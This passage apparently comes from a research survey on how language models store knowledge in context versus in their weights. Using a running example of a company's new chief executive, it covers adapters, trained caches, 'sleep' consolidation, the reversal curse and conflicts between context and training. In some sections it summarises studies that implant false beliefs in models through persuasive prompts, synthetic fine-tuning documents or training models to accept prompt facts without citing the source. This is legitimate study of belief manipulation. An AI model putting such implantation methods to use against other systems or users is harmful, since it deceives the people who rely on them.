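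Revising an adapter proved difficult. Zhong and colleagues tried to generate each new adapter during a conversation from the previous adapter and the latest exchange, and the average F1 on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2. One reason they give is that many different pairs of $A$ and $B$ have the same product, so the numbers in an old adapter are hard to interpret. They had not trained the generator to revise adapters, so the failure may not be permanent. Regenerating the adapter from the original text and the whole conversation worked well. With current methods, if someone replaced Mensah next year, Norvik would do better to keep the old documents and make a new adapter than to update the existing one.

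### Trained caches

A third method trains a key-value cache and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) start with a block of keys and values as small as a short prompt's cache and adjust only this block by gradient descent. At inference, the program loads the block in front of the user's question, and the model attends to it as if the block came from text it had read.

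The training data matters here too. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained the block to predict the text itself, it reproduced the text perfectly in 107 times less memory than a normal cache, but the model did badly on other kinds of questions. They got better results by having the model generate question-and-answer conversations with itself about parts of the text, then training the block on these conversations with the context distillation loss. On collections of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, the trained caches matched the quality of having the text in context while using 38.6 times less memory. Of the three methods, this one loses the least quality, but it requires a separate training run for each collection, which is worthwhile only if many questions follow.

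In one test, a model translated from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a textbook too long for its context. It scored 11 points higher with a cache trained on the whole book than with the book's first 130,000 tokens in context. The model can also answer questions about two texts when their separately trained caches are joined end to end.

A trained cache falls between parametric and in-context knowledge. As is typical of parametric knowledge, it is produced by gradient descent, lasts as long as someone keeps the file, and can be shared by any number of users. But the model reads it through softmax attention, and deleting the file restores the original model exactly. An engineer can find the press release's entries in an ordinary cache, but the entries in a trained cache don't correspond to particular words, so the release can't be removed from a cache trained on it together with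 other documents. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the related point that nobody can directly read, cite or correct adapters generated from documents, or similar encodings, even if someone can regenerate them from text.

### Update frequency

All these methods move information from a part of the model that changes quickly to one that changes slowly or not at all. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) treat this difference in speed as the main difference between the parts of a model. In their view, every part compresses some stream of data into its own numbers. They describe pretraining as a form of in-context learning, with all the training data as the context. On this account, the model learned both names the same way, Adler's from a context of trillions of tokens and Mensah's from one of a few hundred.

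A later paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), defines the update frequency of a set of weights as the number of times they change per unit of time, which is one update of the slowest part of the model. If a fast-weight model reads $L$ tokens for each update of its slow weights, its fast weights have a frequency of $L$. *Nested Learning* places the two main parts of a transformer at opposite ends of this scale. Attention has infinite frequency, apparently because it computes its result afresh for each token instead of adjusting an earlier one, and the frozen MLP has a frequency of zero. Strictly, a frequency of zero requires a different unit of time, such as one token read, because a part that never changes can't supply the unit.

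If these are two ends of one scale, a model can also have parts in between. The proposed continuum memory system replaces the single MLP with a chain:

$$y_t = \mathrm{MLP}_k(\cdots \mathrm{MLP}_2(\mathrm{MLP}_1(x_t)))$$

Each MLP in the chain has its own chunk size $C_\ell$. Its weights stay fixed for $C_\ell$ tokens and then change by the gradient steps accumulated over them:

$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{last } C_\ell \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\, \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L(x_t)$$

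Suppose the first MLP updates every 1,000 tokens and the second every 10,000. Information from the press release could reach the first MLP within 1,000 tokens, but it could reach the second only at that MLP's next update, and the first may have changed several more times by then. An ordinary transformer has one MLP that never updates. TTT-E2E has one group of MLPs that updates every 1,000 tokens and another that never does. The scale itself doesn't mark where a belief would stop being in-context and become parametric.

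### Consolidation during "sleep"

In such a chain, each update of a fast MLP can overwrite what it held. Behrouz and colleagues therefore add a step, which they call sleep, that copies this content into the next slower MLP first:

1. Compute the fast MLP's new weights, but don't apply them yet.
2. Add a small, low-rank set of new parameters to the slower MLP. Train only these, so that the model with the new fast weights gives the same outputs as the model had before the change.
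3. Apply the new fast weights, clear any parameters that earlier sleeps added to the fast MLP, and start using the new ones in the slower MLP.

This is context distillation, except that the old state of the fast MLP replaces the text. The model receives no new input during sleep, so it trains on text it generates. A reinforcement learning step also rewards it for continuing the teacher's text with similar meaning and wording.

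In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about what it has recently read. The procedure fine-tunes a copy of the model on each text it selects and rewards the model when a text improves the copy's performance. This builds on SEAL, an earlier method.

To test whether the procedure stores facts, Behrouz and colleagues gave models passages from SQuAD and later asked questions without the passages.

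| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, never shown the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, ordinary transformer | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four update speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Dreaming accounts for most of the improvement. Sleep raised the score over the base model by about four points without dreaming and by up to 17 with it. The four update speeds added one or two points. The test with 200 passages had 974 questions, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the small lead of sleep over SEAL in an ordinary transformer could be chance. There is also no score with the passage in context, so these results show how much sleep improves on not having read the text, but not how much is lost compared with keeping the text in context.

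A test on Kalamang and Manchu, two languages that the models had not learned in pretraining, provides better evidence for the update speeds. Models learned the languages one after the other and then translated from both. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained, while one with three consolidation stages translated almost as well as when it had learned each language separately. Trained caches and ordinary fine-tuning each did worse than context alone on at least one of the languages.

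Behrouz and colleagues conclude from this approach that "for a continual learner, there is no train or test time". Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, presents the method as a way for models to keep learning new facts after release. The experiments partly support these claims by showing that models can change their lasting weights more than once after pretraining and keep much of what they learned before.

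But the experiments keep training and testing apart. The models first take in a set of passages and then answer questions about them. A test on ARC puzzles used 11 tasks for training and 8 different ones for evaluation. Dreaming also needs a measure of performance to decide which practice texts to reward, and a model in ordinary use would not have one for every press release it reads. Sleep also adds a new boundary, between taking in text and consolidating it. Before the next sleep, Mensah's name might be only in the attention cache or a fast MLP; afterwards, it might also be in a slower MLP.

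### What a longer context saves the weights

These methods assume that weights can do the work of a context. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove a limited result about the opposite direction, that a context can do some of the work of weights. Let $\tau$ stand for the task, meaning whatever distinguishes one possible source of data from another, and $W$ for the trained weights. The mutual information $I(W;\tau)$ measures how much the weights reveal about the task. For a context of $k$ tokens, define

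$$\mathcal{I}_k(\rho) = \text{the smallest } I(W;\tau) \text{ that allows an average error of at most } \rho$$

The proposition is that if $m$ is greater than $k$, and the longer context contains the shorter one, then

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$$

The proof is that a model with the longer context can ignore the extra tokens and use the same weights to do whatever the shorter-context model does. So it never needs more information in its weights, and it may need less.

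Suppose four people are equally likely to be leading Norvik, and the only task is to name the right one without error. If the context has no information about who leads it, the weights must hold two bits of information, enough to pick one of four. They need to hold none if the context always includes the press release.

However, the result concerns only the minimum number of bits the weights must store. A model that always has the press release could store the two bits anyway and still satisfy the proposition, so the proposition doesn't establish what gradient descent will do. It also doesn't establish how many bits each token of context saves. Adding context may not lower the minimum at all, since text unrelated to the task saves nothing.

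Experiments are therefore needed to show whether models store less in their weights when they can look more up in context. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only the context length. Accuracy on questions without supporting text rose until the context reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. The fall fits the idea that longer contexts reduce storage, but the test questions were short, and the researchers suggest that the best training length depends partly on the length of the test items.

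Smaller experiments with artificial tasks had more mixed results. When the training context contained more worked examples, models came to depend more on them for simple operations on bits and strings, but the number of examples made no difference for arithmetic modulo 10.

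## Whether beliefs formed in different ways behave alike

Suppose one model has Norvik's press release in its context, another was fine-tuned on the same text, and both answer "Mensah" when asked who leads Norvik. They may still differ in how they use the information. One might be able to say which company Paul Mensah leads while the other can't, or one might give up the belief as soon as a user objects. If beliefs from context and beliefs from training reliably differed in such ways, researchers could tell them apart by the model's behaviour, whatever happened inside it.

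### The same facts by two routes

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts with putting the same texts in its context. The facts in the texts were invented, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining. The researchers tested the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to several possible answers.

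One set of texts described fictional celebrities, always giving the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film". The model then had to pick the name that matched a description from four options. With the texts in context, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, though guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred one of those names. The near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards names the model had learned to produce in that position, as well as a failure to use the fact.

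This failure is known as the reversal curse. It was milder with 100 invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and in-context learning had a smaller advantage there. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words make a long context harder to use, and the in-context score did fall considerably when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

They also tested syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should infer that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on the premises gave results somewhat above chance, and putting them in the context gave much better results. Some valid syllogisms resemble common word patterns, which may explain why fine-tuning did better than chance.

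The largest test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Here the context was only moderately better, and there were several exceptions to the general pattern:

- Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Other facts in the articles may have helped, as "eagles have wings" could help a model infer that eagles are birds.
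- When the articles gave only a category's parent, and the model had to infer everything else about it, the context hardly helped.
- A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse from context than from fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

The text also differed somewhat between the two routes. Long contexts caused interference, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in context. Many facts appeared in more than one document, which limits how much information was lost, but the comparison may still understate what a model can learn from context.

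### Why a trained fact may not work in reverse

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that next-token training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. For example, training on "The chief executive of Norvik is Paul Mensah" makes "Paul Mensah" more likely after "The chief executive of Norvik is", but does little to make "Norvik" more likely after "Paul Mensah is the chief executive of".

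A single matrix shows the same asymmetry. Storing the value $v = (0,1)$ under the key $k = (1,0)$ gives

$$S = v k^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S k = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = v, \qquad S v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Getting from $v$ back to $k$ requires a second write, $k v^\top$. This is true whether training or reading built the matrix, so fast weights don't by themselves prevent the reversal curse. But a model that has just read the sentence about Norvik can store both directions. By the time it processes "Mensah", that token's running vector may contain information about Norvik, which the model can store under a key for Mensah. An attention cache allows the same thing, which is probably part of why reversal is easier in context.

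Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models trained to fill in hidden words as well as to continue a text. Such training can overcome the reversal curse, but only if the model sometimes has to predict the entity that normally comes first. Their measurements of the models' internal vectors suggest that the models still stored the two directions separately. A model that can name both Norvik's chief executive and the company Mensah runs may therefore have two one-way associations rather than a single fact it can use in both directions.

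Lampinen and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation. They put the training texts in a model's context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and fine-tuned on these along with the originals. This worked about as well as having the texts in context on the celebrity test, and better on several other tests. The added sentences contain no new facts, but they make the model predict "Norvik". A related study, *Latent learning* (2025), brings the relevant training example back into the context without changing the weights. This also improved generalisation, although the experiment assumed a search system that always finds the right example.

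A model may be unable to reverse a fact even when the fact is in its context. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes an in-context version of the reversal curse in small GPT-2 models. After reading "The son of Michael is John", the model has to complete "The father of John is". A model of similar size that read earlier sentences through a compressed memory came closer to preferring the right answer. The slow weights have to learn the ability to use a context flexibly.

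Whether a model can recall a fact from training also depends on which forms of request it has practised. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, taught a two-layer transformer artificial facts about 256 subjects. It could recall them in sequences like those it had trained on, but it scored almost zero on prompts in the style of "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where it had to work out from the examples which kind of fact to give. Fine-tuning on half the subjects in this format let it answer for the other half as well, so those facts were already in its weights. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) found that identical training on new facts led to different recall, depending on which forms of request the model had practised earlier. A model that fails on a reversed or paraphrased question may therefore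 still be able to recall the fact when prompted differently.

### How much new evidence a belief is worth

Two beliefs can also give the same answer now and diverge once new evidence arrives. *Same Answer, Different Future* measures this with a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer with no initial preference, who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, gives the next toss a probability of heads of

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

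One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 0.5 for the chance of heads, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. The study calls the current prediction the belief's content. The belief's weight is the number of new observations it counts for. "Weight" here does not mean a model parameter.

The researchers gave nine open models, from 8 to 397 billion parameters, beliefs about the coin in four kinds of text:

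- a complete record of the tosses
- a summary giving the number of heads and tails
- a statement from a source that the probability of heads has a certain value
- an instruction to assume a certain probability

In models they could run themselves, they also tried steering, with a vector added at a few positions in the record. They then followed every belief with the same new tosses, usually 16, and fitted the model's new estimate to

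$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of heads in the old evidence, $\kappa$ the share in the new evidence, and $m$ the number of new tosses. The slope $a$ measures how much the old evidence still affects the estimate, $S$ measures the effect of the new evidence, and $w$ is the evidence weight.

Suppose changing the old share from 25 to 75 per cent raises a model's estimate by 0.30, and the same change in 16 new tosses raises it by 0.15. Then $a = 0.30/0.5 = 0.6$ and $S = 0.15/0.5 = 0.3$, so $w = 16 \times 0.6/0.3 = 32$. If the old evidence was a record of 64 tosses, the model has treated it as if it were half that many. For the ideal observer, $a = 64/82$ and $S = 16/82$, which gives $w = 64$.

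A record of 64 tosses and a summary of the same tosses contain the same evidence about the coin. Across the nine models, however, the record was worth 20 to 53 observations and the summary 9 to 151. The result also depended on whether the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next one, although an ideal observer would answer both from the same belief. Larger models were no closer to 64:

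| Model | Record, 100 tosses | Summary, 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

In a more direct test on six models, the researchers picked records and summaries that had produced nearly the same next-toss estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary, and in Qwen3-32B they moved it about as far in both cases. When the question was about 100 tosses, no model revised a probability it had been instructed to assume, as the instruction required.

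Steering gave the most striking contrast, although only three models allowed a clear test. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 12 per cent of the steered change remained after 16 new tosses, compared with 42 per cent of the difference that real records had made. In Qwen3-8B, at most 24 per cent of the steered change remained, compared with 43 per cent for real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered change in place, so the new evidence had undone it. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, where three of every four layers have a recurrent state, 40 per cent of the steered change remained when the vector was added at 16 positions, compared with 29 per cent for a real record.

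A recurrent state could explain this, since it might absorb the steered value and carry it forward. But Qwen3.8-27B is also larger and newer than the other two models, and the researchers say their study cannot separate the effects of architecture and model generation.

They propose that these models work out the amount of evidence behind a belief from the text each time they answer, rather than storing a count, and that a steered belief has no text to count from. The best support comes from a test in which three of the models reasoned in writing before answering. They wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and 64 observations then counted as 58 to 67 in either form. The researchers also copied internal vectors from the end of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record's weight stayed at about 2 observations, compared with 21 for the long one.

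For Norvik, this means that a saved note summarising ten news reports about Mensah might respond to a correction quite differently from the reports, even if both lead to the same answer today. But every belief in the study came from the context or from steering, and nobody has measured the evidence weight of a belief from fine-tuning. The researchers suggest training two models to make the same prediction, one on examples of tosses and the other directly on the probability, and comparing how quickly their estimates change.

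### When the context contradicts training

If a user's document says that Mensah leads Norvik but the model's weights favour Ruth Adler, the model's answer depends heavily on how the conversation presents the conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question came with a sentence asserting a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models adopted that answer.

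| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model has answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The last column comes from 100 of the questions. When told to use only the document, every model adopted the wrong answer on all 100. Changing only the instruction can therefore almost completely reverse whether a model answers from its weights or from the document.

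Once the models had given their own answers, they were more likely to keep them when the subject was well known. Claude adopted the wrong answer for 95 per cent of the most obscure subjects and 72 per cent of the best-known ones. That gap suggests that training still matters, but the middle column does not isolate trained knowledge, because the model's first answer is also in the conversation and the context therefore contains both rival answers. The models also answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the answers they defended or gave up were wrong.

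In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked nine models each question 100 times in 20 wordings and tested whether a model clearly favoured one answer, was split between several, or had no preference. Adding a text that supported the right answer usually made the answers more consistently right. The features of a text that best predicted success were similar for most kinds of initial belief, but differed when a model had consistently favoured a wrong answer. A text that settles a split belief may therefore be less effective at correcting a firm false one.

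In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B the same false facts through a persuasive system prompt, through fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents in which the fact was true, or by editing the trained matrices directly. The prompted and fine-tuned models used the facts in related tasks. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F might use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The edited models mostly failed to apply the facts in this way.

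The prompted and fine-tuned models differed more when challenged. When the researchers told them to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns, the prompted models often gave it up. The fine-tuned models usually defended it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge, as with a false law of gravity. So beliefs from context can allow more flexible inference, as in Lampinen's tests, and still be easier to dislodge. But the prompted models were given one prompt and the fine-tuned models tens of thousands of documents, so the amount of evidence may explain some of the difference. Giving up a false claim after thinking about it is also reasonable.

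Revision within a context can be incomplete too. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave models a statement such as "The meeting is on Thursday" and later a correction. In eight of nine models, the earlier mention of the old value still made that value more likely in later predictions, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats, or a factor of roughly 2 to 10. In six models, this influence reached the answer through later parts of the text, including the correction itself.

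### Tests of recurrent states and fast weights

Few comparable tests cover models that store what they read in a matrix. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size trained on the same data. They hid a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as Australia's capital, in a text of 9 or 31 lines. Two worked examples showed the model that it should answer only from the text.

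In the four larger pairs, Pythia repeated the falsehood 95 to 97 per cent of the time with the longer texts, while Mamba did so only 29 to 76 per cent of the time. When they didn't repeat the falsehood, three of the four Mamba models mostly gave the answer they had learned in training, and the other often gave neither answer. The gap remained when Sadi and colleagues counted only facts that both models knew. The largest Mamba could report a true statement from the text in 7 of 8 cases where it had not known the fact beforehand, so a failure to read the text does not fully explain the gap.

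This does not show that Mamba is better at rejecting falsehoods, because the examples asked for an answer from the text, which made repeating the planted statement the correct response. The reading test doesn't rule out weak storage either. A weakly stored statement may be enough to produce the answer when the weights contain no competing answer, but not when they do. In the largest Mamba, the rate fell from 94 per cent on the short texts to 76 per cent on the long ones, while Pythia's barely changed, as would be expected if the recurrent state were gradually losing the statement.

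Most tests of fast weights measure retrieval. The memory in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) retrieved hidden items from texts 32 times as long as those it had trained on, and rereading a text improved its accuracy. TTT-E2E failed at such tests once the item had left its attention window. Saka also tried questions that require combining several passages, and found that updating the weights on the passages first made almost no difference when the model also had them in context.

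Recall of the facts that Saka managed to store by repeated training also depended on the format of the question. A 27-billion-parameter model answered 78 per cent of reworded questions correctly in the plain question-and-answer layout used in training. In the normal chat format it answered only 30 per cent correctly, compared with 80 per cent when the fact was in the prompt. Patches made from a prompt were similarly sensitive to wording.

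Some tests of memory layers do go beyond simple lookup, such as the questions by Kim and Kothari about objects that had moved. But several basic comparisons are missing from the published work:

- Nobody has put one set of invented facts into a cache, a recurrent state, fast weights and slow weights in comparable models, and then given all of them the same tests.
- Nobody has tested whether a model that updates its own feed-forward layers can reverse a fact, or use it in a syllogism, after the text has left its attention window.
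- Nobody has argued with such a model to see whether it defends a belief that is only in its fast weights.
- Nobody has measured the evidence weight of such a belief.

### Changing the training but not the storage

Several experiments keep information in the same place but change how the model learns to use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They used either one repeated statement or 24 varied examples, including questions and consequences.

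The researchers then scored each answer both for mentioning the fact and for drawing the right conclusion from it. Models trained on the repeated statement scored 26 to 28 points lower for conclusions than for mentions, compared with 3 to 4 points lower for models trained on varied examples. When the researchers trained 20 facts into the weights one after another, the model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts if it was trained on repeated statements, and 46 per cent if it was trained on varied examples. Later training had not erased everything, because even when a model trained by repetition could no longer answer any question about a fact, typically 69 per cent of the original rise in the statement's log-probability remained.

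Saka's work includes an even closer comparison, using one rule about groups of three numbers and the same set of weights. After training on the text of the rule, the model could recite it perfectly but scored only 0.50 (chance) when applying it to new cases. Context distillation on judgements the model had made with the rule in its prompt raised the score to 0.86. With the rule in the prompt, the model scored 0.88.

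In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) left the information in the context and changed the training instead. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the relevant fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag and counted how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts.

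Much of that rise reflects a change in how the model presents the fact, because the original model's answers often followed the prompt but cited the fact's source. Internal measurements suggest a deeper change as well. When the original model processed a false fact from the prompt, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in its internal vectors, but they were not prominent in the trained model's. When challenged, the trained model maintained the facts better than the original did, but not as well as models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

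These results are evidence that storage alone doesn't explain the differences in behaviour. Facts in slow weights can be rigid or flexible depending on the training examples, and facts in a prompt can come to behave much more like trained ones. A model can also give very different weight to two descriptions of the same coin tosses, even when both are in the context.

How a belief is stored probably still matters, because a cache keeps details that a recurrent state or updated weights may have lost. The remaining gap under pushback might also come from storage, or it might come from the amount of evidence, since one sentence in a prompt is much less evidence than 10,000 documents.

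An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone where Mensah's name is stored. If a model names him as Norvik's chief executive but can't say which company he runs, it may have been trained on the fact in only one direction, or it may be a small model that uses its context poorly. If it can answer both questions, it may have the press release in its context, or its training may have included the reverse sentence.

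## Lines drawn by where, how and for how long a belief is stored

If a model's answers don't reveal where it keeps a belief, one could still define the two kinds of belief by the storage itself, as ordinary usage does. A model that writes the press release into its weights seems to break this definition, and that suggests an argument that the distinction has collapsed:

1. A belief is parametric if the model stores it in weights.
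2. Some models store what they read in weights.
3. Those weights do the same work as trained ones.
4. So a single state can be both in-context and parametric, and the two terms no longer divide anything.

Premise 3 blocks the reply that fast weights are weights in name only. Behrouz and colleagues, in *Nested Learning*, support it by comparing an ordinary feed-forward layer with a linear-attention layer whose starting matrix comes from training. If each layer has a single matrix, and $a_t$ is the vector that arrives from attention, the two layers compute

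$$y_t = W_0\,a_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_t = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,a_t$$

The sum is the only difference, and plain gradient descent would also have built $W_0$ by adding up outer products. Behrouz and colleagues conclude that there is no clear distinction between training and test time.

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, give some reason to doubt premise 3. They gave four small models 50 examples that used invented words. They either left the examples in the context or took 2 or 20 gradient steps on them, changing all the weights. When asked for a fact from the examples, every model was always right with the examples in context, and right at most 5 per cent of the time with only the updated weights. One of the models did not get past 5 per cent even after 200 steps. Models recall many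 facts from their pretrained weights far better than that. But they can also do better with weights written during use. After Saka's twenty passes over a sentence, a model recalled it every time in the original wording. The premise is false of some models and closer to true of others, so the distinction needs a better defence.

### Parameter or activation?

A more direct reply is to deny premise 2, that some models store what they read in weights. Programmers distinguish parameters, which a program loads from a file, from activations, which it computes from the input. By this standard, everything a model computes from the press release is an activation, even a rewritten feed-forward matrix. Kim and Kothari make nearly the same distinction when they separate "test-time memory", which includes fast weights, from the slow parameters. The distinction is easy to apply, since anyone can check which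 numbers were loaded from the file.

However, training also computed the numbers in that file from text. To separate them, the definition must specify "text from this session", which makes it depend on time rather than place. Alternatively, the definition could depend on what the numbers do, so that a matrix is a parameter if it multiplies the vectors of later tokens. But then a linear-attention head holds activations if the program keeps the keys and values, and parameters if it combines them into a matrix, although the outputs are identical.

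Researchers who classify memory by where it is stored disagree about borderline cases, and even about the key-value cache. Niu and colleagues count caches and the hidden states of recurrent networks as activation memory, but they discuss DeltaNet, whose memory is such a hidden state, under parametric memory. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, classify the key-value cache as parametric memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) puts information in hidden states in a separate category, latent memory. *KEEP* (2026), which describes a memory system for robots and similar agents, treats stored caches as a further kind, neither parametric nor latent.

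Where a belief is stored can also depend on the output format an engineer chooses. Charakorn and colleagues found that their hypernetwork can learn to output a compressed key-value cache instead of an adapter. If beliefs are classified by where they are stored, Mensah's name would be parametric in the adapter and in-context in the cache.

Still, where information is stored can affect what a model does. In one of Niu and colleagues' tasks, a model had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract them according to an invented rule. Qwen3-1.7B solved 26 per cent of these problems with the examples in context, 41 per cent after two gradient steps on them, and 64 per cent with both. Neurons associated with the comparison were more active when the examples were in context, and those associated with the calculation were more active after the weight updates. The researchers measured this activity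 without changing it, so the differences may not explain the scores. The experiment also compares two clear cases, a cache and ordinary weights, so it doesn't help classify a DeltaNet state.

### Learned by gradient descent?

Other replies reject premise 1 because they hold that a belief can be in the weights without being parametric. One of them also requires that gradient descent put the belief there. This requirement is attractive because training adjusts the weights to make the training text easier to predict. What a model learns this way has therefore been tested against some evidence, while nothing tests the cache entries for the press release.

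As it stands, the criterion lets in too much. Irie and Gershman show that the update in Gated DeltaNet is also a gradient step. With gate $\lambda$ and writing strength $b$, the loss is

$$L(S) = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\lVert v - \lambda S k \rVert^2 + \frac{1-\lambda}{2b}\,\lVert S \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong value for the current key, and the second is the penalty behind Mamba-2's decay, divided by $b$. A step of size $b$ gives exactly the Gated DeltaNet rule. Liu and colleagues work in the opposite direction, rewriting some gradient-trained memories as linear attention, which also makes it hard to separate training from updating a recurrent state.

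A defender could count a belief as parametric only if it was stored by gradient descent on the error in predicting text. That would exclude Gated DeltaNet's loss and include TTT-E2E. But Tandon and colleagues derive TTT-E2E from a key-value memory in three steps, and this line falls partway through them. They trained a 760-million-parameter model at each stage. Replacing the separate key-value losses with the prediction loss lowered the models' loss on text from 2.819 to 2.806, while each of the other steps changed it by only 0.001. So the prediction loss matters, but it is harder to believe that it turns what a model has picked up about Mensah from an in-context belief into a parametric one, when in both cases the model reads the same document and the program resets the weights afterwards.

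Adapters cause the opposite problem. Charakorn and colleagues' hypernetwork generates an adapter from a document without taking gradient steps on that document, so by this criterion an adapter that has held Mensah's name for a year still holds an in-context belief. Calling that belief parametric because gradient descent trained the hypernetwork would make the contents of an ordinary cache parametric too, since gradient descent also trained the matrices that compute the keys and values.

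One starting point that Eyuboglu and colleagues tried for a trained cache was the ordinary cache for the first tokens of the text. Before training, that cache is a clear case of in-context storage. After one small gradient step, its contents would count as parametric under this criterion, although the model reads them in the same way and gives almost the same answers.

### Kept after the session?

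Premise 1 might also be wrong because it ignores time. Perhaps weights hold a parametric belief only if they outlast the session. Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as in-context learning because what the model has learned does not persist once the context is gone. Persistence is probably the line that matters most to users, since a person who opens a new conversation tomorrow will want to know whether the model still has the news about Norvik.

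But how long a state lasts depends on what happens to it later. Suppose two operators run identical models, and both models take the same gradient steps on the press release. One operator will reset the weights tonight and the other will save them. Until the reset, the two models have the same weights, give the same answers and respond in the same way to anything else they read. If duration decides which kind of belief a model has, the first model's belief is in-context and the second's is parametric. And if an operator hasn't yet decided whether to save the weights, we can't tell which kind that model has.

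Operators can make almost any kind of storage last longer. The system in *KEEP* saves key-value caches in a computer's main memory, which is slower but larger than the graphics chip's, and loads the relevant ones when an agent needs them. *Latent Merger* (2026) points out that a program can also store a generated adapter and activate it later without putting the document back into the prompt.

How long a belief is stored is also a matter of degree. A chat might last an hour or a month, an adapter as long as a project, and a set of trained weights until the company replaces the model. The terms "fast" and "slow" depend on how models are normally trained. Irie and Gershman note that the terms fit poorly when an online learning algorithm also updates the slow weights at every time step.

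### Can anyone recover the source?

Under the remaining criterion, a belief is in-context if someone can still reread or remove the text behind it, and parametric if training or compression has merged that text with everything else. This criterion is also inconsistent with premise 1, and there are strong practical reasons to use it. If the press release is a forgery, Norvik needs to withdraw it without losing everything else the model has learned. A cache also lets the model reread the exact wording when a new question makes some detail important.

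The criterion separates a cache from a recurrent state but groups the recurrent state with the trained weights, even though the state may last only a few minutes.

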